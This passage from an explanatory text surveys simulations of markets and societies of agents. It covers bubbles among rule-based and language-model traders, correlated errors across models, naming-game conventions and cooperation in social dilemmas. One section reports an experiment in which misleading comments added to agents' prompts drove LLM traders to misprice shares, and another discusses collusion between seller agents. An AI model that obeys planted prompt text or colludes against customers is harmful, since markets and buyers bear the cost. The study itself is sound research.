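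Duffy and Ünver had tuned the model to the prices and trading volumes of the human experiment, so its good fit to that experiment is only weak evidence for the model. Tests against other experiments were more informative. In the market of Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux, where the fundamental value stays constant, people produced bubbles in four of eight sessions. Without retuning, the programs produced them in 95 of 100 and traded much less than people did.

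In another experiment, Vivian Lei, Noussair and Charles Plott split people into buyers, who could never resell, and sellers, who could never buy. This ruled out buying to resell at a higher price, but bubbles still appeared. Duffy and Ünver's traders, retuned for this market, also produced bubbles.

A bubble is therefore poor evidence that traders are speculating, or even reasoning about each other. But psychology is still part of the explanation, because Duffy and Ünver built anchoring, the well-known human bias of sticking close to the last price, into their traders. They also chose the range of random prices. If they had set the ceiling at twice the fundamental value instead of four times, prices would have settled at the fundamental value. Ladley concludes that the model shows only that bubbles need very little strategy, not that the market's rules cause them. The model also cannot explain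 why bubbles disappear once people have played the game a few times, since its traders never gain experience.

### Language models as investors

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with language models and compared them with people in 19 markets. Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash, and could trade for 30 periods. A share paid 0.40 or 1.00 per period with equal probability, cash earned 5% interest, and each share was worth 14 at the end. The fundamental value was therefore 14 throughout, which is the average payment of 0.70 divided by the interest rate of 0.05.

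In most of the model markets, 20 copies of a single model traded with each other. In three others, six models competed, with four copies of each. The table shows the reported errors as a typical distance between the price and 14.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | well below 14, then recovery |
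| Mistral Large | 2.4 | small bubble, then a crash |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | steady rise without a crash |
| All six models mixed | 2.4 | two markets near 14, one bubble |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | large bubble |

The models also varied less in their trading strategies than people did. Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such markets to imitate human ones or to pilot human experiments. All six models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones. Bubbles were largest with GPT-3.5, the oldest of the six.

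Lopez-Lira (2025) did find bubbles in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*. The simulated market is closer to a real exchange, with an order book that keeps unfilled orders from one round to the next. The agents differ in strategy, information and starting wealth, and they stick to the strategies in their prompts, such as buying undervalued shares or following trends. A bubble among agents told to follow trends comes partly from the prompt, so it does not contradict Henning and colleagues, who told every agent only to maximise its profit.

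In other experiments, such as *Machine Spirits* with its six forecasters, agents submit forecasts instead of orders. María del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Cars Hommes (2025) also used forecasting markets in *Can Generative AI Agents Behave Like Humans?* and found that language models with a memory of three periods were not fully rational, much like people. The models broadly reproduced the difference in human behaviour between markets where high forecasts raise the price and markets where they lower it, but they differed less from one another than people do.

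The task probably explains much of the disagreement about bubbles. In Henning and colleagues' market, a model can calculate the fundamental value with one division, and if the price reaches 20, it gains by selling. In a forecasting market that rewards accuracy, knowing that value is less useful. If the other five agents forecast 20, the pricing formula above puts the price near 19, even if the sixth forecasts 14. The sixth agent would be more accurate if it also forecast 20, so a bubble can persist even when all the agents know the fundamental value.

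Duffy and Ünver's traders mostly repeat the last price and still produce a realistic, hump-shaped bubble, so a similar bubble among language models would not show that the models share human greed or fear.

### One model or many

Many people worry that a market in which most traders run on one language model would be riskier than a mixed one. The argument needs three premises:

1. Copies of one model make the same mistakes.
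2. Different models make sufficiently different mistakes.
3. Other traders do not correct the mistakes before they move the price.

GPT-3.5 fits the first premise. Its copies overestimated the next price by 2.41 on average, and every copy's forecasts had a statistically significant bias. Some of this bias may come from the copies trading together, because they all saw the same rising price.

The second premise is only partly true. If $N$ traders make errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, the variance of their average error is

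$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* estimates both terms by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removing the part of each order that responded to the gap between price and fundamental value. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and mixing models could not reduce it below 0.010. By the formula, two models would leave about 0.016 and eight about 0.011. Mixing therefore removes up to half of the shared variation, and adding a second model achieves half of that reduction. Not all of this variation is error, since a trader may have good reason to respond to a trend or an analyst's opinion.

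More capable models were more alike, and using models from different companies made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern outside finance in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers.

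Shared information can matter more than a shared model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports that language models improved pricing in its simulated markets. The researchers then added eight comments per round to every agent's prompt, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

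The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures obedience to the prompt. Each market used a single model family, so the experiment didn't compare markets with one model to markets with several. Two other families, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also went wrong under the same comments, which suggests that mixing the three would have given limited protection.

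Henning and colleagues directly compared mixed and single-model markets, though on a small scale. The average squared pricing error was 5.9 in the mixed markets and 9.0 across the six kinds of single-model market, so mixing did better than picking one model at random. But four of the six kinds of single-model market had smaller errors than the mixed markets, and one of the three mixed markets produced a bubble. As with collusion, the effect of mixing depends on which models are mixed.

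The mixed markets also give little sign that the better-informed models profited by correcting the others, which is consistent with the third premise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had priced the share best in their own markets, but Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro finished ahead of both. The differences were small. An agent that never traded would have ended with about 674 on average, and the most successful model ended with 690.

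Traders can also differ without running on different models. The 25 Santa Fe traders all ran the same program and differed only in the rules they had evolved. The cryptocurrency agents acted almost independently when they read different documents. But in the Santa Fe market, bubbles appeared when the traders kept disagreeing, and the price was calmest when they agreed, because they had settled on a correct forecast.

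## How agents settle on shared conventions

Drivers have to keep to the same side of the road, but neither side is better. If they all expect the others to keep left, they will keep left too, and the same goes for the right. Any shared forecast therefore comes true, unlike at Arthur's El Farol bar, where any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong.

Situations like this are coordination problems. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out the version that the philosopher David Lewis used in 1969, in which two players earn 1 each if their choices match and 0 if they don't:

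| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, so a driver can't tell from the payoffs alone which side to take. Drivers settle the choice by convention, which is the solution that a group follows because its members expect each other to follow it. Without a convention, as Young (1996) points out in *The Economics of Convention*, drivers who met would have to get out and negotiate.

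Following a convention differs from cooperating because no one gains by breaking a convention alone. A driver who switches to the right while everyone else keeps left risks a crash, whereas a seller in the pricing table gains by undercutting a partner who prices high. Young (2015) notes in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that pure coordination needs no punishment, because failing to coordinate is harmful in itself. The difficulty is in reaching a convention when nobody is in charge.

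### The naming game

The standard model of this process is the naming game, in which a population has to agree on a name for an object. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues gave each agent an initially empty store of names. In each round, the program picked a speaker and a hearer at random.

1. The speaker says a name from its store, chosen at random, or invents one if the store is empty.
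2. If the hearer already has that name, the round succeeds, and both agents delete all their other names.
3. If the hearer doesn't have it, the round fails, and the hearer adds the name to its store.

With four agents, a short game could go like this:

| Round | Speaker, hearer | Name | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | dax | failure | dax | dax | – | – |
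| 2 | 3, 4 | fep | failure | dax | dax | fep | fep |
| 3 | 2, 3 | dax | failure | dax | dax | fep, dax | fep |
| 4 | 3, 1 | dax | success | dax | dax | dax | fep |
| 5 | 1, 4 | dax | failure | dax | dax | dax | fep, dax |
| 6 | 4, 2 | dax | success | dax | dax | dax | dax |

In round 6, agent 4 was as likely to say "fep" as "dax". If it had said "fep", agent 2 would have added that name to its store and the game would have continued.

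If the game continues indefinitely, the agents will eventually agree on one name, and after that nothing can change. From any position, one agent could happen to speak twice to each of the others, using the same name every time. A hearer without the name adds it the first time and deletes all its other names the second time. In a group of four, this takes six rounds. Such a sequence is unlikely, but its probability is never zero, so the game cannot go on forever without agreement.

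In simulations, the number of rounds to agreement grew roughly as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. A population twice as large therefore needs about 2.8 times as many rounds, or 1.4 times as many per agent. The agents invent about $N/2$ different names, which spread through failed rounds. For most of the game there is little apparent progress toward agreement, and then one name takes over quite suddenly.

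This assumes that anyone can meet anyone. Baronchelli (2017) reports in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* that if agents stand in a line and talk only to their neighbours, the time to reach agreement grows as $N^3$, so twice as many agents need eight times as many rounds. Neighbourhoods settle on their own names early, and the borders between them move slowly. People behaved similarly in an experiment by Damon Centola and Baronchelli that Young describes, in which 24 to 96 people had to name a face in a picture. When anyone could meet anyone, one name had displaced the rest by round 24. On a ring where each person had four neighbours, five local names formed, with contested borders between them.

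### Adaptive play

Young's model of adaptive play allows conventions to change, as real ones sometimes do, whereas agreement in the naming game is permanent. Each player looks at a random sample of what others did in the last $m$ periods and chooses the best reply to it. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the player picks an action at random instead. A driver whose sample contains three cars on the left and two on the right will usually keep left.

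A few random choices rarely matter, because the rest of the sample outweighs them. Occasionally, enough of them occur close together to change other players' best replies, and the population quickly switches to another convention. Conventions therefore last for long periods and change suddenly.

If errors are rare, the population spends most of its time in the convention that is hardest to dislodge, which need not be the best one. Imagine two technical standards. Firms that both use A earn 10 each, and firms that both use B earn 8 each. When the two differ, the firm with B still earns 6 and the firm with A earns nothing. If a share $p$ of the sample uses A, then A is the better choice only if

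$$10p > 6p + 8(1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Errors must make up just over a third of a sample to move firms from A to B, but more than two thirds to move them from B to A. So B prevails in the long run, and every firm earns 2 less than it would under A.

### Labels that became classes

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) uses the same kind of agent to study how people divide property. Two agents meet, and each demands 30, 50 or 70% of a pie. If the demands add up to more than 100%, both get nothing. Otherwise each gets what it demanded. Every agent remembers what its last $m$ opponents demanded and nearly always makes the demand that would have earned it the most against them.

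When all agents look alike, the only stable norm is an equal split, but the population can take a very long time to reach it. Suppose an agent's last ten opponents demanded 70 six times and 30 four times. Demanding 70 would earn it 28 on average, 50 would earn 20 and 30 would earn 30, so it demands 30. If five opponents had demanded 70 and five had demanded 30, demanding 70 would have been best. An agent that has never met a demand for 50 has no reason to make one. In one such population, the agents went more than a billion periods without settling on an equal split, and averaged only about a quarter of the pie each.

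Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent a label, dark or light, that had no bearing on its abilities. Agents now remembered dark and light opponents separately. With 50 agents of each kind, a memory length of 20 and random choices 20% of the time, different starting positions led to different societies. In one, nearly everyone shared equally. In another, after 225 periods, agents split the pie equally with their own kind but split it 70–30 in the dark agents' favor when the two kinds met. In a third, the dark agents also dominated the light agents, who had no settled norm even among themselves.

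The inequality arose by chance and persisted because of what agents expected from each other. A light agent that demands half from a dark one gets nothing, because the dark one demands 70. The light agent does better by accepting 30, which confirms what dark agents expect. As with the convention of driving on one side of the road, nobody gains by breaking this one alone, although half the population would be better off with a different one. The model contains no prejudice or coercion, but that doesn't rule them out as causes of real class systems, and Axtell and colleagues accept that coercion can also produce such systems.

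Memory makes a bad state last longer, because a run of unusual demands counts for less when agents remember many others. With ten identical agents and 10% random choices, moving from quarrelling to equal shares took over 100,000 periods on average with a memory of 13, and about a million with a memory of 18. The wait also grew exponentially with the number of agents. Random choices shorten the wait, and without them a population that had forgotten the equal split would never return to it. Class systems lasted longer still, and escapes from them were too rare to measure even with only ten agents of each kind. Equal sharing is the most stable outcome in theory, but a society might not last long enough to reach it.

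### Language models choose a name

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), published in *Science Advances*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a version of the naming game in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents simultaneously chose a name from a fixed list, which in most runs consisted of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed an agent its last five rounds and its score. It described a game with a single partner and didn't mention a group, although the program kept changing the partner. Groups of agents using Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 all reached a shared name.

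More surprisingly, the groups settled on some names more often than others, even when their agents, tested alone, had shown no preference.

Two agents with no initial preference between names can still settle on one more often than the other. Suppose they choose between A and B with equal odds at first, but after a mismatch each picks A with probability 0.6. They match on A in the first round in a quarter of games and on B in another quarter. In the remaining half, their first match is on A with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. If agents keep the name they first match on, they settle on A in about 60% of games. Testing an agent with an empty memory can't reveal this preference, because it appears only after a mismatch.

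Most of the same team then studied larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They limited the choice to two words and measured how likely a model was to say each one after every possible memory. Two words allow four outcomes per round, so five remembered rounds give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ full memories. The simulated agents then drew their words from these probabilities instead of querying the model, and the results closely matched those from direct queries.

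Interaction between agents could strengthen, create or reverse a model's preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When choosing alone between "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his". Small groups usually agreed within a few rounds per agent, and luck played a large part in which word they chose. Luck mattered less in larger groups. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest group size shown and in all runs at the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

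### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the original experiment had shown spontaneous conventions. They pointed out that the program cut an agent's list of names down to the last one that had matched, which makes later matches more likely. They also suspected that the models had learned the outcome from their training text. When they showed the prompt to 14 models and asked about it, most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would end in general agreement.

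In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that cutting the list of names is a standard part of the naming game. Agreement within pairs can also hinder agreement across the group, since different pairs may settle on different names. When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, every reply said one opponent. The models recommended sticking to the first successful name, which would have kept the group divided. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned a name they had all agreed on and moved to another without outside pressure, which no textbook account of the game would suggest.

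In later experiments, Saab and Abdallah (2026) showed their agents all ten names in every round (*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*). For each of five models, groups whose agents had a memory of three or ten rounds still reached full agreement at some point in every run.

The suspicion about training text is harder to dismiss, but training text explains only part of the result. A model may well have learned from it to repeat what worked, but that habit doesn't determine which name wins, and changing who meets whom can change the winner. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 agents on different networks. Each agent chose names using a table of GPT-4o's response probabilities, based on its last five rounds. "She" beat "he" in every run when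 any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. The agents were identical in both cases, so the result passes the check for emergence in which only the interaction changes. Because the agents only follow a table, they also can't be steering the group towards an ending described in the training text.

The agents' individual choices may also be fairly simple to explain. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a rule called fictitious play described their Gemini 2.0 Flash agents well. An agent following this rule predicts that its partner will act as recent partners did and chooses the best reply, much like a player in Young's model.

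### Copies, mixtures and memory

Most of these groups consist of copies of one model, which might agree just because they share the same preferences. None of Saab and Abdallah's 45 runs without memory ended in agreement. In the last round, two agents chose the same name 21 to 26% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Shared preferences therefore produce some matches, but agreement across the group required a record of past rounds.

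Agents do seem to agree more easily when they are copies of the same model. Groups of ten Qwen2.5 agents of three sizes agreed and stayed in agreement. When two agents running on another small model, TinyLlama, replaced two of them, groups with random pairing still did so in all three runs. When the two replacements ran on Yi-1.5-6B instead, the groups reached agreement but never held it through the last 20 rounds. Groups made up only of Yi agents ended in agreement in 17 of 18 runs, so Yi was not bad at the game. In another mixture, Yi agents met agents using a different name about a thousand times but adopted the other's name at most 3% of the time, and the group kept ending split eight to two by model. The models were small and each mixture had few runs, so these results suggest that mixed populations may have trouble agreeing, but they don't predict how current models would behave.

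Memory has less predictable effects on language models than on Young's agents. Qwen2.5-14B groups ended in agreement in five of nine runs with a memory of three rounds, but in only one of nine with a memory of ten. The model gave too much weight to the latest round. When it was shown one name for two rounds and then another for one round, it favoured the last name 92% of the time, compared with 25% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, who put 16 agents on eight networks, found that groups with a longer memory settled more slowly on well-mixed networks and faster on clustered ones. On the clustered networks, however, groups that settled sooner usually got stuck with several local names.

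### Overturning a convention

Once a group has a convention, a minority that never stops using a different one can sometimes convert everyone else. Theoretical models put the minority needed at 10 to 40% of the group, and an experiment with people found 25%. In the original experiment with language models, it ranged from 2 to 67%, depending on the language model.

Passaro and colleagues measured this share in populations of 10,000 agents. Each population started in full agreement on one of two words, while committed agents at random positions always said the other. The table gives the median share needed to convert the population in at least half the runs. The favoured word is the one the population tends to choose when any agent can meet any other.

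| Model | Anyone can meet: favoured word | Anyone can meet: other word | Four neighbours: favoured word | Four neighbours: other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% | 42.2% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 10.2% |

The group bias also makes a convention that the model favours harder to overturn, especially with Llama. Llama populations that started in agreement on "her" switched to "his" without any committed agents, so "her" was hardly a convention there. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, limiting each agent to four neighbours made both words easier to overturn. A test in which any agent can meet any other can therefore overstate how stable a convention will be in a real network.

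The minority's position in the network matters as much as the model. On a network where a few agents have many connections and most have few, the median share of committed agents needed was 35% when they had the fewest connections, 16% when they were placed at random and 3% when they had the most. In a population of 10,000, about 260 well-connected agents repeating the same word could have the same effect as 1,600 placed at random.

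## How agents come to cooperate when cheating pays

A driver gains nothing by being the only one to break a convention. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by cheating, but if all cheat, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The pricing table is a social dilemma when two sellers play it once. The sellers cooperate by pricing high and cheat, or defect, by pricing low. Game theorists call a two-player game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

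Cooperation in this sense is good for the players but may be bad for everyone else. If two sellers keep prices high because each fears the other's response, economists call it collusion, and customers pay more. Few people object when five fishing crews limit their catch for the same reason, since the fish survive. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) leaves open how to build agents that cooperate when society benefits but refuse to collude when it doesn't.

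### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one program defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Every program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the one with the highest average score won.

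The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit-for-tat, which opened by cooperating, won both. Entrants in the second tournament did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect at the end. Its matches ran from 63 to 308 rounds and averaged 151.

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent within a match. Over 151 rounds against a program that always defects, it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 150, while the defector earns 155. With any partner that never defects first, it earns 453. It won the tournaments by scoring well with many partners. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it goes back to cooperating when its opponent does, it does not try to outscore its opponent, and it is simple.

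Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate relative that checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent seems random or hostile, won 31%. The field suited tit-for-tat because entrants knew the results of the first tournament and many wrote programs that would cooperate with its winner. On average, the programs cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, most of the top places went to strategies produced by automated training rather than human design. These appear to have done well partly by exploiting weak opponents. Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of any original entry.

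Tit-for-tat also does poorly when players make mistakes. Suppose two copies are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperation, and they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Meanwhile, each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. When 1% of moves were reversed at random, cooperation in the original field fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth.

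### Punishing those who do not punish

In a group, an agent that retaliates by defecting hurts everyone, including those who cooperated. Axelrod's 1986 norms model therefore let agents punish individuals. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model and described its rules in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Each of 20 agents gets a chance to defect, which earns it 3 and costs each of the others 1. If everyone defects, each gets 3 − 19 = −16.

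When an agent defects, each other agent sees it with probability $S$. The program draws a new $S$ for each opportunity to defect, and the agent knows the value before it chooses. A witness can punish the defector, which lowers the defector's score by 9 and the witness's by 2. Each agent has two traits. Its boldness is the highest $S$ at which it will defect, and its vengefulness is the probability that it will punish a defection it sees. After every four rounds, agents with high scores leave extra copies of themselves and agents with low scores leave none. The copies' traits occasionally change at random.

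The norm against defecting usually collapsed in this model. Only the punisher loses points for the act of punishing, while everyone shares the benefit, so agents that leave punishing to others do better. Vengefulness falls, and then boldness rises. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone they see ignoring a defection. The point losses are the same for both kinds of punishment, and vengefulness governs both. With the metanorm, the norm held in all five of Axelrod's runs of 100 generations each.

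Galan and Izquierdo ran this version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. The problem is that the norm works too well at first. If everyone is fully vengeful, a defector gains 3 while each of the others loses 1, which puts it 4 ahead. It can expect to lose $19 \times 9 \times S = 171S$ in punishment, while each of the others can expect to spend $2S$ on punishing it. Defecting therefore gives it an advantage only if

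$$4 > 169\,S, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad S < 2.4\%$$

Hardly anyone sees the few defections that remain. A witness who ignores one saves 2 and risks a penalty of 9 from each of 18 others, again with probability $S$. On average, the witness does better by ignoring it if $S$ is below 2/162, or about 1.2%. Once most defections are this hard to see, evolution no longer favours vengeful agents, and vengefulness drifts down until agents again gain from defecting openly.

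Oddly, raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost all runs, because more frequent defections gave agents a continuing reason to punish. Other changes quickly destroyed the norm, such as cutting what both the punisher and the punished lose in metanorm punishment to a tenth, or changing the rule for which agents leave copies.

Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results. It also found that the norm did not require a link between the two kinds of punishment, whereas Galan and Izquierdo thought a lasting norm unlikely without one. Both replications reproduce the early success, but the million-generation runs are better evidence on whether a norm lasts. In those runs, whether it lasts depends heavily on details that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily.

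### Apples and wolves

Cooperating in these models takes a single move, but in real dilemmas people often have to learn how to cooperate or how to cheat. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied games in which agents cooperate or defect through a series of many small moves. Their agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values.

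In one game, Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a while. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Hitting the rival earns no reward, but removing it leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less often when apples were plentiful.

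More patient agents were more aggressive, whereas in the repeated pricing game patience helps sellers cooperate. Shooting another agent takes time now but lets the shooter collect apples alone later, so an agent that gives more weight to future rewards has more reason to shoot.

A larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The larger network helped agents learn the harder behavior in each game, so greater ability alone does not make agents more or less cooperative.

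### A habit of being agreeable

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so language-model agents might cooperate out of habit, much as Isabella in Smallville rarely refused a suggestion. One way to test this is to remove every strategic reason to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas just once, with instructions to maximise their own points. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund.

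Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, but it contributed only about 20% of the time in the three-player game. Earlier studies had attributed defection to training that teaches models to reason step by step, but Gemini 3 Flash also defected with its reasoning switched off. Qwen3-30B, a small model without such reasoning, defected too.

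A habit of being agreeable therefore cannot explain why these newer models cooperate in other versions of the games, at least under the same instructions. They might behave differently if given a vaguer goal, because an agent told to maximise its own points has a clear reason to defect in a single game.

Tewolde and colleagues then added reasons to cooperate, one at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
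- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player sees what its new partner did in the last three rounds. In a fuller version, it also sees how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **A mediator.** Players can hand their decision to a program whose plan everyone knows.
- **A contract.** Players can agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

The table shows average scores, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

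| Condition | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection slightly worsened outcomes when the game was played once, because it removed the few cooperators. It improved outcomes when the game was repeated or agents had a mediator or a contract, because models that cooperated well earned more.

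### Meeting again

The jump from 0.07 to 0.59 shows that repetition accounts for much of the cooperation among these models. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, cheating a cooperator gives the cheater 3, and mutual defection gives each player 1. A grim trigger therefore deters cheating if the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%.

Changing that chance from 80% to 70% or 90% made little difference. All three values are above the threshold, so the models may still have taken that chance into account. A test at 30% would be more informative, because models that still cooperated would be responding to the repeated format rather than to the value of future rounds.

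In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten-round games against other models and simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the defection. This was not necessarily a mistake, because defecting is the equilibrium strategy in a game with a known last round. But GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round, which suggests that it was not calculating the value of future rounds. It did start to cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

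GPT-4 coordinated poorly in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players each choose between football and ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it earns 10 and the other earns 7. If they choose different events, both earn nothing. People often take turns, which gives each an average of 8.5. When GPT-4 faced a program that alternated, it kept choosing its own favourite. The two chose the same event only half the time, so GPT-4 averaged 5 and its partner 3.5.

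When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's moves, it got them right from the fifth round on. When they prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns, also from the fifth round. In an experiment with 195 people, this prompt increased successful coordination in the Battle of the Sexes and slightly increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

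Later models differed widely on the same coordination problem. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated games and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate. A model's ability to retaliate therefore does not reliably predict whether it can share gains by taking turns, and a cartel whose members rotate customers would need both skills.

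### Knowing what others have done

Agents that never meet the same partner twice cannot retaliate against one who cheated them, but they can refuse to help someone with a bad record. Vallinder and Hughes tested this with a donation game. In each round, the program pairs 12 agents at random, and one agent in each pair can give some of its resources to the other. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. If both have 10 units and the donor gives 5, the recipient ends up with 20 and their total rises from 20 to 25, but the donor is left with 5 instead of the 10 it could have kept by giving nothing.

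No two agents meet twice. The donor sees what share the recipient last gave away, what share the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the half with the most resources survive. New agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next generation. All agents in a run use the same model.

Over ten generations, average resources grew with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54% of their resources, compared with 44 and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some level of generosity to succeed, though five runs are too few to show what that level is.

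Vallinder and Hughes also shortened the record to one step. Cooperation among Claude agents then grew less, and some Gemini groups lost the improvement they had shown. Information about others therefore helped, but part of the effect may come from the models' own generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The researchers note that a proper test would compare newcomers' strategies while keeping the rest of the population fixed.

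Punishment helped some groups and harmed others. In one version, a donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters, and their average resources rose. Gemini agents used it in 14% and became much poorer.

The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested made poor use of reputation. A fuller record lowered their score from 0.32 to 0.23, although a longer record had helped the Claude groups. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Unlike in the Claude groups, six different models played one another, and agents did not inherit advice from successful predecessors. Either difference could explain the weaker result. The result still casts doubt on reputation as a safeguard where strangers use different models.

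### Talking about a shared lake

Agents in the donation game learn about each other only from the record, but the five agents in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) can talk. They share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

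The agents can safely take 50 tons a month together, or 10 each. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. After another month at 12, only 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents can take only 8 each, which empties the lake. Each has caught 32 tons, compared with the 120 it could have caught over a year at 10 a month.

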